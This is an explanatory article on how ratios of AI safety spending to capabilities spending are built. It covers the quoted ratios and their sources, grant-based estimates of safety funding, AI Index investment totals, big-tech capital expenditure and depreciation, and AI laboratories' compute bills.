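# Total AI investment as the denominator in ratios of AI safety to capabilities spending

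## What the ratio compares and where the quoted figures come from

The safety-to-capabilities ratio compares what the world spends on making artificial intelligence safe with what it spends on making it more powerful. People who think AI safety is underfunded often quote it, usually as a round number. The quoted values range from about 100 to 1 up to 10,000 to 1. A ratio of 1,000 to 1 means that $1,000 goes to capabilities for every $1 that goes to safety.

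The safety figure is the numerator and the capabilities figure is the denominator, although published ratios usually put the larger number first. AI safety here mostly means work on preventing severe harm from advanced AI systems, including alignment research, which tries to get systems to do what people intend. Capabilities spending should mean money spent on making AI systems more powerful. No published total measures exactly that, so the ratios have to use totals compiled for other purposes.

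### Why people read the ratio as a sign of neglect

The argument comes largely from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find where money and careers do the most good. Its members commonly judge a problem by its scale, how solvable it looks and how neglected it is, meaning how few resources it already attracts. Neglectedness matters because returns diminish, so the first million dollars in a field usually pays for better work than the hundredth. Hilton, who wrote a 2022 profile of AI risk for the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, put the spending comparison under neglectedness, alongside an estimate that only about 300 people worldwide worked directly on preventing an AI-related catastrophe (with a 90 percent interval of around 100 to 1,500).

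A lopsided ratio does not by itself prove that more money would help. Stephen McAleese, who compiled grant data in *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* (updated January 2025), thinks the field is short of money, but also of talented researchers and people able to lead them. SERI MATS, a training program for safety researchers, drew 460 applicants in summer 2023 and accepted about 60. McAleese estimates that the program cost less than $1 million and guesses that it was limited by a shortage of mentors rather than money. The dollar ratio would be steep even if equal numbers of people worked on safety and capabilities, because frontier development needs chips and buildings, while much of the spending on safety research goes to salaries.

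Another argument that AI safety is underfunded does not use capabilities spending. The Stanford economist Charles I. Jones asks how much it would be worth paying to reduce the risk from AI. *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, a forum post about Jones's paper, explains the reasoning. US policymakers value a statistical life at around $10 million, which implies that avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 per person. If AI poses at least that much risk over the next decade, spending very large sums makes sense even for someone who cares only about people now alive. Jones concludes, as Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) reported, that the United States should spend at least 1 percent of its GDP on reducing AI risk. The forum post puts that at roughly $290 billion a year. The "3 OOMs" in its title are three orders of magnitude, a factor of a thousand,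 between what safety gets and what Jones's model implies it should get. This gap is easy to confuse with a 1,000 to 1 ratio between capabilities and safety spending.

### Why neither side has an official statistic

The denominator is hard to measure because Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta report their capital spending without separating AI data centers from others, as AIAIAI.FYI's *AI investment ticker*, a running online estimate, points out. Even a perfect count of AI data centers would mix purposes, because the same kinds of chips train new models and answer customers' questions. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Gan (2026) models a laboratory that divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. Under that division, comparing a laboratory's whole computing bill with its safety spending counts the computing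 used by customers and safety researchers as capabilities spending. Gan's split is a modeling device and is not evidence of how any actual company divides its computing power.

The numerator depends on how safety work is defined. McAleese counts work on reducing risks from advanced AI, such as existential risk, and leaves out fairness, privacy, disinformation and effects on the labor market. A broader definition would make the numerator larger. Some work also counts as both safety and capabilities research. McAleese credits OpenAI with inventing reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers, and treats this as a contribution to safety. The same method helped turn language models into products people would pay for. A commenter on McAleese's post added that useful AI needs some steering, which is partly why AI companies fund this sort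 of research. Two accountants at one of these companies could therefore reasonably classify the same project differently.

### The quoted versions

An early version of the ratio, from 2017, put funding for AI research at something like 100 times funding for AI safety research. Both sides of the comparison were research funding, and no calculation accompanied it. The remark relied on the intuition that 1 percent is a strangely small share of a project's effort to devote to making sure the project does what it should. As a rough check, the Centre for Effective Altruism estimated total AI safety spending in 2017 at about $9 million, a figure McAleese cites. The ratio would then imply about $900 million for AI research, which is probably right only if AI research is defined fairly narrowly.

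Hilton's profile for 80,000 Hours, published five years later, used around $50 million spent in 2020 on reducing the worst risks from AI as its numerator and "billions" spent on advancing capabilities as its denominator. Hilton's summary doesn't calculate a ratio. A denominator of $2 billion would give 40 to 1 and $9 billion would give 180 to 1, so the wording is compatible with the older 100 to 1 figure but doesn't confirm it. The numerator was also uncertain. In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord had put 2020 spending on AI risk between $10 million and $50 million, and the lower figure would make these ratios five times as large.

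Larger multiples appear in later advocacy. *The AI Belief-Consistency Letter*, an undated appeal for more alignment funding, states that capabilities spending is "1000x greater than alignment spending". The numerator in this ratio is alignment spending, which is only part of AI safety spending as most funders understand it.

Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google who co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, has drawn much of the recent attention to the figure of 2,000 to 1. He gave interviews to two podcasts, *Modern Wisdom* and *Making Sense*, in April 2026. According to Shortform's summary of the first, Stuart Russell estimates that for every $2,000 spent on increasing AI's power, $1 goes toward making it safe. Summify gives the same numbers in a summary that appears to cover the *Making Sense* interview, but there the $1 pays for "AI safety research", which is narrower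 than making AI safe. Neither summary gives a year for the ratio or a total for either side.

Harris also told *Modern Wisdom* that "trillions of dollars" are going into AI, according to The Singju Post's transcript (2026). Combining that figure with the 2,000-to-1 ratio would be a mistake, because Harris gave no period for the spending. Two trillion dollars at that ratio would also imply $1 billion for safety, many times what the grant data support for any recent year.

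Russell is a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and one of the best-known academics speaking about AI risk. An even larger ratio, 10,000 to 1, is also attributed to Russell. No original source or calculation by Russell has surfaced for either ratio. In a July 2024 talk, *AI: What If We Succeed?*, Russell mentioned plans to invest a trillion dollars in a coming generation of data centers and put the cash value of human-level AI at 15 quadrillion dollars or more, but gave no ratio of safety to capabilities spending. The figures may come from one of Russell's many other appearances. *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023), prepared for a US Senate forum that December, mentions earlier written testimony to a Senate subcommittee in July.

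One possible ingredient does exist. *Human Compatible AI and AGI Risks* (2025), a summary of an interview with Russell, has companies investing about $500 billion in 2024 in developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what a human mind can do. It adds that the sum might double in 2025. The summary is second-hand and should carry little weight, but the arithmetic is instructive:

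| Assumed capabilities spending | Safety spending implied by 2,000 to 1 | Safety spending implied by 10,000 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $250 million | $50 million |
| $1 trillion | $500 million | $100 million |

The $50 million matches Hilton's figure for 2020, and the $100 million is close to what later grant data suggest. Russell may have based the 10,000 to 1 ratio on either figure or on neither, and working backward from the ratio cannot show which.

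Russell's 2024 talk also raises a difficulty for the comparison. Russell called the phrase "making AI safe" a conceptual trap because it suggests that AI systems arrive ready-made and a separate group must then tame them. Russell wants developers to build systems that are safe by construction, and called for AI safety companies comparable in scale to today's AI companies. Investment in such a company would pay for both safety and capability, so it is unclear which side of the ratio it belongs on.

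### How much money goes to safety

The best public evidence for the numerator comes from grant databases. McAleese puts 2023 spending on AI safety at about $46 million for Open Philanthropy, the largest funder, about $30 million for the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $4.3 million for the Long-Term Future Fund. The total, roughly $80 million, omits smaller funds, most individual donors, academic grants and AI companies' own spending on safety. McAleese separately estimates $11 million for academic research in 2023 and $32 million a year for companies. Adding these brings the total to about $120 million, with a little double counting because Open Philanthropy also funds some of the other funders.

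The company estimate is by far the weakest part. McAleese guessed the size of the safety teams at DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Conjecture, multiplied by a typical salary, and doubled the result to cover other costs. The doubling is a rule of thumb based on the tax returns of two nonprofits, whose total expenses were 1.6 and 3.3 times their wage bills. This gave $32 million, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. McAleese considers the estimate conservative, since a company such as OpenAI probably spends far more on computing than a nonprofit does. The estimate is also old, as it assumes Anthropic has 164 employees and a safety team of 10 to 40. A current figure that included the chips used for safety experiments could be many times higher, and the companies hold the records needed to calculate it.

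McAleese's data stop at 2024, and nobody seems to have published a comparable first-hand total for 2025 or 2026. Individual grants suggest growth. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) to Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit. It equals more than three quarters of the foundation's AI safety spending in 2023. But large grants often cover several years (an $11 million grant to a Berkeley research center in 2021 covered five), so it would be wrong to count the whole sum as 2026 spending. The same article also reports a projection by Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, that AI wealth could add $40 billion a year to American philanthropy of every kind, not just AI safety, if Anthropic and OpenAI went public.

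The ratio's numerator and denominator may not be independent. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that major safety donors such as Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz hold much of their wealth in assets that depend on AI. If so, a fall in the value of AI companies would shrink both.

A much larger total comes from Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a critic of the movement who maps the organizations and donors concerned with existential risk from AI. In November 2025, Fortune (2025) reported Weiss-Blatt's finding that a small circle of donors had put more than $1 billion into studying or reducing that risk. Weiss-Blatt's map of October 2026 gives a total of $2.879 billion. Both figures cover multiple years, and the 2026 total also includes projected grants that no organization has yet received. A multi-year total can be far larger than an annual one. Open Philanthropy's cumulative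 AI safety grants, about $336 million in McAleese's data, are seven times what it spent in 2023 alone. Comparing the $2.879 billion with a single year of AI investment would therefore greatly overstate safety spending relative to investment.

### Three kinds of denominator

Published estimates of the numerator, though incomplete, are in the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars a year. The figures used for the denominator differ more in what they measure. Some writers use investment deals, usually taken from the AI Index, a yearly Stanford University report that adds up the money flowing into AI companies. Others use the largest cloud companies' capital expenditure on data centers. Fortune (2026), in an article on Russell's warnings about the AI race, cited analysts who expected such spending on AI to exceed $600 billion in the United States that year. The third option is the budgets of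 the laboratories that develop the models, especially their spending on computing.

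## What the AI Index investment totals count

The *AI Index Report 2026*, the latest edition of the AI Index from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), puts global corporate investment in AI at $581.69 billion for 2025. This total is the sum of financial deals in which investors buy shares in AI companies, lend to them or take them over, not the amount spent on building AI. How well it stands in for capabilities spending depends on which companies and deals it includes.

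### How Quid compiles the total

The data come from Quid, a company that analyzes business records and large collections of text. The appendix to Stanford HAI's full *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) describes the method. Quid searches more than 8 million profiles of public and private companies worldwide. Its deal data come mainly from Capital IQ, a financial database, with Crunchbase filling gaps and helping to capture young startups. To find the AI companies, Quid searches business descriptions and websites for "artificial intelligence," "AI," "machine learning" or "deep learning." It sorts these companies' deals into four categories, which add up to corporate investment.

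| Category | What it counts | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Private investment | Sales of newly issued shares or debt to selected investors, such as venture capital funds | $344.66 billion |
| Mergers and acquisitions | Purchases of more than 50 percent of the existing ownership of a company, division or product | $214.44 billion |
| Minority stakes | Purchases of less than 50 percent of that existing ownership | $22.59 billion, together with public offerings |
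| Public offerings | Sales of shares or other financial instruments to the public to raise capital | Included in the row above |

The first three definitions are Quid's. The fourth is from Our World in Data's *Global external corporate deals involving AI companies, by type* (2026), a chart that republishes the series.

The private investment total covers only companies that have raised more than $1.5 million. For this threshold, Stanford HAI counts money raised since 2013 in the main text but since 2015 in the appendix. The discrepancy should hardly change the total, because it can affect only companies that have raised $1.5 million or less since 2015. Deals with undisclosed values leave a larger gap because they add nothing to the total. They made up 324 of the 5,505 private investment events in 2025.

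The keyword search selects companies by how their descriptions and websites present them, and the published method does not separate the AI part of a deal from the rest. If an insurance group matches the search, the full price of a stake in it goes into the total. For example, Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* (2023) lists a $1.48 billion purchase in Grupo de Inversiones Suramericana, a Colombian financial and insurance company, as the second-largest minority stake of 2022.

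### Narrower figures within private investment

Two subsets of private investment come closer to what people usually mean by capabilities spending. Companies working on generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, raised $170.87 billion in 2025, about half of all private investment. Quid finds these companies with a separate keyword search, which Our World in Data's *External funding for privately held generative AI companies* (2026) warns can misclassify some of them.

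The other subset is "AI infrastructure/models/research/governance," one of 25 focus areas into which Stanford HAI divides private investment. It received $143.22 billion, or 42 percent. Stanford HAI cautions that the category combines several kinds of work and does not precisely measure any of them. It also includes governance, some of which might belong in the numerator.

Many companies must be in both subsets, so adding the two totals would double-count investment. A developer of large language models, for instance, fits both descriptions. The sum would be $314 billion, leaving only about $31 billion of private investment for everything else, but the other 24 focus areas alone received about $166 billion.

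### Acquisitions

Mergers and acquisitions made up 37 percent of the 2025 total, and they are the hardest part to justify counting as capabilities spending. When one company buys another, the money goes to the selling shareholders. The new owner may then spend more or less on research, and the purchase price does not indicate which.

The largest acquisitions of 2022 show that the category can include deals with little connection to AI development. According to Stanford HAI, they were Nuance, which makes speech recognition and healthcare software ($19.80 billion), Citrix, which sells software for remote work ($17.18 billion), the antivirus company Avast ($8.02 billion), the industrial software company AspenTech ($6.34 billion) and Vivint, which sells home security systems ($5.54 billion). These five deals made up about two thirds of the total value of AI acquisitions that the 2023 edition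 reported for that year. Nuance can reasonably be called an AI company, but the prices of Citrix and Vivint are much harder to count as money spent on making AI more powerful.

Some acquisitions are clearly connected to AI development. The 2025 timeline in Stanford HAI's 2026 report includes OpenAI's $6.5 billion purchase of IO, a startup designing AI hardware, and Alphabet's agreement to buy the energy company Intersect for $4.75 billion plus debt, to build data centers faster. Even in these cases, the buyers are paying for what the sellers have already built, and further development costs extra.

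The categories can also miss a deal that is plainly about capabilities. In July 2025 Google hired key staff from Windsurf, a startup whose AI writes code, and agreed to pay $2.4 billion to license some of its technology, but did not buy the company. The payment seems to be neither an acquisition nor a minority stake under Quid's definitions.

### Money raised and money spent

Private investment is a better candidate, because the buyer of newly issued shares pays the company itself. But a company that raises money does not have to spend it the same year. Suppose a laboratory raises $12 billion in 2025 and spends it evenly over three years. The investment series would show $12 billion in 2025 and nothing in 2026 or 2027, while the laboratory would spend $4 billion each year.

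The investment total for 2025 is probably much higher than what AI companies spent out of investors' money that year. When fundraising is steady, the money companies spend from earlier rounds roughly offsets the money they save for later, but private investment rose by 127.5 percent in 2025.

A few very large deals make the timing problem worse. Stanford HAI counts 28 private investment events of more than $1 billion in 2025, up from 15 the year before. OpenAI's $40 billion round alone would be nearly 12 percent of the year's private investment, so the annual figure depends partly on when one company closes a deal. When companies do spend the money, some of it goes to sales staff, offices and serving customers.

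### Fields outside general-purpose AI

The total covers AI in every industry. In 2025, investment by focus area included $11.75 billion for medical and healthcare, $10.58 billion for pharmaceuticals, $7.94 billion for autonomous vehicles and $6.52 billion for financial technology. Whether these belong in the denominator depends on what the ratio compares. To match McAleese's narrow definition of safety work, the denominator should leave out software that reads medical scans or prices loans. It is less clear whether to leave out data management ($31.58 billion), cloud computing ($10.31 billion) and semiconductors ($4.40 billion), which may all contribute to more powerful general systems. The published figures do not separate the part that does.

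In 2022, medical and healthcare received more private investment than any other focus area, at $6.1 billion. The largest private deal that year was $2.54 billion for GAC Aion, a Chinese electric car maker, more than four times the $0.58 billion that Stanford HAI recorded for Anthropic. The 2025 total still includes other kinds of companies, but much more of it goes to those building AI models and the infrastructure for them.

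### Companies that work on safety

The AI Index investment totals include funding for safety-focused companies. Anthropic describes itself as an AI safety and research company, and the 2022 figures count its $0.58 billion as ordinary private investment. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024) also names Anthropic among the companies whose large funding rounds lifted generative AI investment to $25.2 billion in 2023. The keyword search does not filter companies by purpose, so Anthropic's $13 billion round of September 2025 should count too.

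The two sides of the ratio overlap. All of Anthropic's funding goes into the denominator, including whatever part pays for safety research, and McAleese's numerator includes an estimate for Anthropic's safety team. How a laboratory's money is classified matters far more for the numerator than for the denominator. If $1 billion of the 2025 round were for safety, removing it would lower the $581.69 billion total by less than 0.2 percent, but the same $1 billion would be more than eight times McAleese's estimate of about $120 million for all safety spending in 2023.

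A grant to a safety nonprofit buys no shares and creates no debt, so it fits none of Quid's four investment categories. Coefficient Giving's $36 million for Redwood Research, for example, should be absent from the investment total.

### What the total leaves out

The total also omits much capabilities spending. Our World in Data's *Global corporate investment in AI* (2026), which presents the same series, notes that the series excludes companies' internal research and development, their capital expenditure and public funding, and therefore underestimates global spending on AI. When Alphabet pays Google DeepMind's researchers out of its advertising revenue, no outside investor is involved, so Quid has no deal to record. The same is true when an AI startup pays for research with subscription income. The Index reports capital expenditure and laboratory compute spending separately and does not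 include them in the $581.69 billion.

The series excludes the internal spending of public companies such as Microsoft, but its deals can involve public companies. Quid's database includes them, and Citrix and Avast were both publicly traded when their buyers acquired them. Our World in Data's description of the series as excluding publicly traded companies is therefore too strong for the deals.

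The totals also omit state money. China channels much of its public investment through government guidance funds, which are meant to earn a return while serving the state's priorities. Stanford HAI cites an estimate that these funds invested $912 billion in companies of all kinds between 2000 and 2023, including $184 billion in AI firms. The Index shows $131.83 billion of private AI investment in China from 2013 to 2025. Leaving out the funds makes China look like a much smaller investor than it is. In 2025 its private total was $12.41 billion, compared with $285.88 billion in the United States.

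The $184 billion estimate covers 24 years, so adding all of it to a single year's total would overcorrect. Spread evenly, it comes to less than $8 billion a year, although the real spending was surely uneven. Some of it may also already be in the total, since the appendix lists governments among the holders of minority stakes that Stanford HAI includes in the data.

### The totals from 2021 to 2025

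The table below shows the last five years of the series in the 2026 edition, in billions of dollars. The last column is the total minus the two larger categories.

| Year | Corporate investment | Mergers and acquisitions | Private investment | Minority stakes and public offerings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 360.73 | 175.36 | 145.40 | 39.97 |
| 2022 | 253.25 | 121.39 | 113.01 | 18.85 |
| 2023 | 201.00 | 82.26 | 104.34 | 14.40 |
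| 2024 | 253.02 | 92.19 | 151.48 | 9.35 |
| 2025 | 581.69 | 214.44 | 344.66 | 22.59 |

Corporate investment fell by $159.73 billion, or 44 percent, between 2021 and 2023. Mergers and acquisitions account for $93.10 billion, or 58 percent, of the fall, and private investment for about a quarter. Stanford HAI reported at the time that generative AI funding nearly octupled between 2022 and 2023, while the total was still falling, so the fall does not show that the world nearly halved its effort to build more powerful AI. Our World in Data points out that interest rates and investor sentiment can move the total for reasons unrelated to AI.

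Our World in Data's charts convert the series to 2021 dollars using the US consumer price index, so their figure for 2025 is lower than the $581.69 billion in the AI Index. The adjusted figures show what else the money could have bought, but do not account for the falling price of AI technology. Dividing an adjusted investment figure by an unadjusted safety figure gives a ratio that is too low for any year after 2021.

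### How much a past year can change

The AI Index's figure for total AI investment in 2021 has more than doubled since it was first published. It was $176.47 billion in Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2022* (2022), $276.14 billion in the next year's report, and $360.73 billion in the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025). It was unchanged in the 2026 report.

| Edition | Total for 2021 | Mergers and acquisitions | Private investment |
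|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $176.47 billion | $72.03 billion | $93.54 billion |
| 2023 | $276.14 billion | $119.66 billion | $125.36 billion |
| 2025 and 2026 | $360.73 billion | $175.36 billion | $145.40 billion |

More than half of the increase came from mergers and acquisitions. Stanford HAI explains that Quid keeps adding companies to its database, which can raise the figures for past years. The database grew from over 6 million profiles in the 2022 edition to over 8 million in the 2023 edition. The 2025 edition still listed "over 8 million", although the total for 2021 had risen by another $85 billion by then. Another possible cause is the keyword search. Many companies have added AI to their descriptions since 2022, and their old deals could be counted once they match the search. This is a guess, as Stanford HAI does not mention it.

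Large deals can also move between years. Stanford HAI attributed the growth in acquisitions in 2021 partly to the Nuance and Avast deals, but the next edition listed both among the largest deals of 2022, probably because the buyers announced them in 2021 and completed them in 2022.

Recent revisions to the total have been much smaller. The figure for 2024 was $252.33 billion in the 2025 edition and $253.02 billion in the 2026 edition, a change of 0.3 percent, all of it in private investment. The generative AI figure seems less stable. Stanford HAI first put it at $33.94 billion for 2024. A rise from that to $170.87 billion in 2025 would be about 400 percent, but the 2026 edition describes the increase as "over 200%". This suggests the 2024 figure was later revised upward, perhaps to about $50 billion.

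Because of these revisions, comparisons between years should use totals from a single edition. The first published totals were $176.47 billion for 2021 and $189.59 billion for 2022, which would suggest growth of 7 percent. But in the 2023 edition, where both years come from the same version of the database, Stanford HAI reported a fall of roughly a third.

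## What data-center and laboratory spending figures count

The AI Index deal totals leave out most of what large technology companies spend on their own data centers. Writers who want to include this money use capital expenditure, or capex, which is spending on long-lived assets such as buildings, chips and power equipment. Laboratory compute spending, the amount an AI developer pays for computing in a year, is much narrower and comes closer to capabilities spending, but figures exist for only a few companies and many come from press reports.

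### How companies report capital expenditure

Capex appears in a company's cash flow statement, usually on a line called purchases of property and equipment. It covers assets the company expects to use for more than a year, including land, buildings, servers and cooling equipment, but also offices and delivery vans. Companies report salaries, electricity and ordinary rent separately, as operating expenses.

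A typical one-gigawatt AI data center costs $38 billion up front but only $0.9 billion a year to operate, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Servers are the largest up-front expense. Beancount's *Alphabet Q4 2025 Earnings* (2026) quotes Alphabet's chief financial officer, Anat Ashkenazi, as saying that about 60 percent of the company's investment went to servers and 40 percent to data centers and networking equipment.

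Whether capex includes leased buildings and equipment depends on the type of lease and on the company. Payments under an operating lease, which is ordinary renting, are not included. A finance lease is more like buying on credit. The company records the asset from the start but pays for it over several years, so a strict count of cash purchases leaves it out. Microsoft's headline figure includes new finance leases at full value, while Meta's includes the principal it repays on its finance leases that year. A new $10 billion finance lease would therefore raise Microsoft's total by $10 billion at once and Meta's only gradually.

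Fiscal years differ too. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta use the calendar year, but Microsoft's year ends in June and Oracle's in May. Microsoft's fiscal 2025 therefore runs from July 2024 through June 2025. Six months make a large difference when spending rises quickly. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) put what appears to be the large cloud companies' combined capex at $140.6 billion in the last quarter of 2025 and $156.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026, an increase of 11 percent.

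### Depreciation

Capex records the whole price of a server around the time the company buys it, although the server will run for years. Depreciation spreads the price over the asset's expected life. Suppose a company spends $10 billion on a data center, with $6 billion going to servers that should last six years and $4 billion to buildings and networks that should last twenty (round numbers chosen for the example). If nothing has any resale value, the annual depreciation is

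$6 billion ÷ 6 + $4 billion ÷ 20 = $1.2 billion.

The company's capex is $10 billion in the first year and zero afterward. Its depreciation is $1.2 billion a year for six years, then $0.2 billion a year until the buildings and networks are written off. Both eventually total $10 billion, but in the first year capex is more than eight times depreciation.

Capex far exceeds depreciation at companies that are expanding quickly. Alphabet's capex was $91.4 billion in 2025 and its depreciation was $21.1 billion, according to VectorShift's summary of the company's earnings call. The depreciation covers older purchases as well as new ones, and it will keep rising as Alphabet brings more equipment into use. If the company in the example bought an identical data center every year, its annual depreciation would reach $7.2 billion by the sixth year.

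Depreciation better measures the equipment a company uses up in a year, while capex better measures the money it commits to new equipment. Depreciation also depends on how long the company expects its equipment to last. If the company in the example expected its servers to last five years instead of six, it would record $1.2 billion a year in depreciation instead of $1 billion, without spending any more.

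### Totals for 2025 and 2026

Two widely quoted totals for the 2025 capital expenditure of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta differ by about $51 billion. Bloomberg calculated $359 billion, up from $31 billion a decade earlier, according to Axios' *The AI investment surge is getting even bigger* (2026). The Financial Times put the total at about $410 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026).

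Neither outlet seems to have explained the difference, but the most likely cause is how each counted Microsoft's spending. A count that used Microsoft's fiscal year and left out finance leases would be much lower than one that used the calendar year and included them, possibly by enough to explain the whole gap.

Spending plans for 2026 rose during the year. Bloomberg's *Big Tech to Spend $650 Billion This Year as AI Race Intensifies* (2026) added up the four companies' forecasts in February. That month, the analyst Patience's *AI Capex 2026* (2026) gave a range of $660 billion to $690 billion for five companies, including Oracle. By April the total for the four was about $725 billion. The newest guidance, reported by Fortune in October, is about $220 billion for Amazon, up to $205 billion for Alphabet, about $170 billion for Microsoft and up to $145 billion for Meta. The total is $740 billion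 if Alphabet and Meta spend their maximums.

Growth rates should use the same count for both years. The increase is 81 percent on one count, from $359 billion to $650 billion, and 77 percent on the other, from $410 billion to $725 billion. Comparing $359 billion with $725 billion mixes the two counts and makes spending appear to double.

### The AI Index figure for Google

The AI Index's capex figure for Google is worth checking before use because it conflicts with the company's reported results. Stanford HAI states that Google reported more than $150 billion of capex in 2025, but its parent company, Alphabet, reported about $91 billion, according to Constellation Research's *Alphabet plots massive CapEx increase for 2026*. The same results included a plan to spend $175 billion to $185 billion in 2026, roughly double the 2025 amount, which would not be the case if Alphabet had spent more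 than $150 billion in 2025.

A second check also supports $91.4 billion, rather than $150 billion, as Alphabet's 2025 spending. Bloomberg's *Alphabet Plans Record Spending in Race to Win AI Customers* (2026) reported that the 2026 plan exceeded the company's spending in the previous three years combined. Alphabet spent $52.5 billion in 2024, so with $150 billion for 2025, those two years alone would total $202.5 billion, already more than the plan. With $91.4 billion, they total $143.9 billion, which leaves room under the plan for 2023 spending.

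The error overstates Google's spending by at least $58 billion, or nearly two thirds. This is a guess, but the error may come from misreading the chart next to the statement, which shows five companies, extends to 2026 and has an axis running to $400 billion.

### Multi-year commitments

Some larger figures are commitments to spend over many years. By late October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion in future spending, by Bloomberg's count (The Next Web, 2026, *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out*). This total includes data centers, equipment, energy, leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI. Dividing it by one year of safety funding would compare spending spread over decades with spending in a single year.

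Anthropic's commitments show how far apart the two kinds of figure can be. The company disclosed them as it prepared to sell shares to the public, first in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) and then in an amendment a week later. According to Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile by a company that researches private firms, the amendment lists about $895.4 billion in purchase commitments and leases. Of this, $69.8 billion, or 8 percent, is due within 12 months of September 30, 2026. About half of the total is due before 2031 and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) had put the company's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion, based on the first filing.

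A commitment also differs from an expense because much can change before the money is due. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time, while its obligations to cloud companies are long-term.

Spending can also come years after it is announced. OpenAI signed a $300 billion cloud contract with Oracle in September 2025, but Stanford HAI notes that it runs for five years beginning in 2027. That averages $60 billion a year, with none in 2025 or 2026. Stargate, the data-center venture that OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and MGX announced in January 2025, plans to invest between $100 billion and $500 billion by 2029, so its total is also uncertain. Other announcements overlap with annual capex. Google's promised $40 billion for Texas through 2027 will presumably appear in Alphabet's capex as the company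 spends it, so adding it separately would count it twice.

### How much capital expenditure is for AI

The four companies do not report AI capex separately, so outsiders have to estimate it. Amazon's total includes warehouses and delivery equipment, and its plan to invest over $35 billion in India by 2030 covers both AI and logistics. Ordinary cloud capacity, which stores files and runs websites, is another large non-AI expense. Alphabet's 60 percent for servers is not an AI share, because servers also run search, video and email.

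One rough method treats spending before the AI boom as a baseline. Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, according to the headline of a February 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. If ordinary business still needed only the old amount, the other three quarters of today's capex would be for AI. This estimate probably includes some growth in warehouses and ordinary cloud services that would have happened anyway, and leaves out earlier spending that was already for AI. Another headline in the collection attributes Microsoft's recent $68 billion of additions to physical assets to AI-related purchases, which supports the view that AI explains most of the recent growth.

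Another way to estimate AI's share of capex is to start with spending on AI chips. Epoch AI's database of AI chip sales estimates this spending from financial reports and company disclosures. The cost of the buildings, networks and power equipment that the chips need would have to be added. The total would include chips that companies use for advertising or rent to customers.

Even spending that is clearly for AI may not buy computing right away. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) notes that some of the year's capital spending goes toward future capacity and the upkeep of existing systems.

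Much AI computing also has little to do with developing the most capable models. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI together had 20 to 30 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. Google and Meta owned about a third, but part of it served Google's cloud customers and the recommender systems that choose what users see. As a first guess, Epoch AI assigns half of the two companies' capacity to their AI laboratories, roughly 15 percent of the world total. Together, the five developers would then have had 35 to 45 percent, part of which they used to serve customers.

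### What laboratories spend on computing

Figures for laboratory compute spending avoid some of these problems because they start from the developers' bills. Epoch AI keeps a database of annual compute expenses, which it distinguishes from the upfront cost of building data centers. Most of these expenses are payments to cloud companies for rented computing. Rent spreads the cost of a data center over time, much as depreciation does, so a laboratory's annual bill reflects the computing it uses that year more closely than a cloud company's capex does.

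The table shows Stanford HAI's figures from this database, in billions of dollars. Research includes training new models, and "unattributed" means the available reports do not break down the amount. The splits for Anthropic in 2024 and OpenAI in 2025 are inferred from Stanford HAI's totals and components.

| Company and year | Research | Serving customers | Unattributed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
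| OpenAI, 2022 | – | – | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 4.0 | 1.8 | – | 5.8 |
| Anthropic, 2024 | 1.5 | – | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| OpenAI, 2025 | 8.3 | 8.0 | – | 16.3 |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 4.1 | 2.7 | – | 6.8 |

Research was about half of OpenAI's computing bill in 2025 and 60 percent of Anthropic's. Counting OpenAI's full bill as capabilities spending, rather than just the research portion, would therefore roughly double its ratio of capabilities to safety spending. Spending on computing for customers also supports capabilities indirectly, since the revenue helps pay for research.

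The data are less exact than the decimals suggest. In *AI Companies Documentation* (2025), You, Croxton and colleagues explain that the database relies on company disclosures and press reports. They rate each figure by how credible its source is. The OpenAI figure for 2022 was a projection of $416 million for "computing and data", so it includes an unknown amount for data.

OpenAI's 2024 total also depends on an accounting choice. According to Epoch AI, the reports listed $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for serving customers and $1 billion for research computing, but OpenAI had spread the research computing cost over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumes two years, which would mean OpenAI incurred $2 billion in research computing costs in 2024. Research and training would then rise from $4 billion to $5 billion, and the total from $5.8 billion to $6.8 billion. The underlying documents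 date from September 2024, so they include projections for the rest of the year.

The $1.8 billion presumably leaves out what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models in its own products. Those costs appear in Microsoft's accounts.

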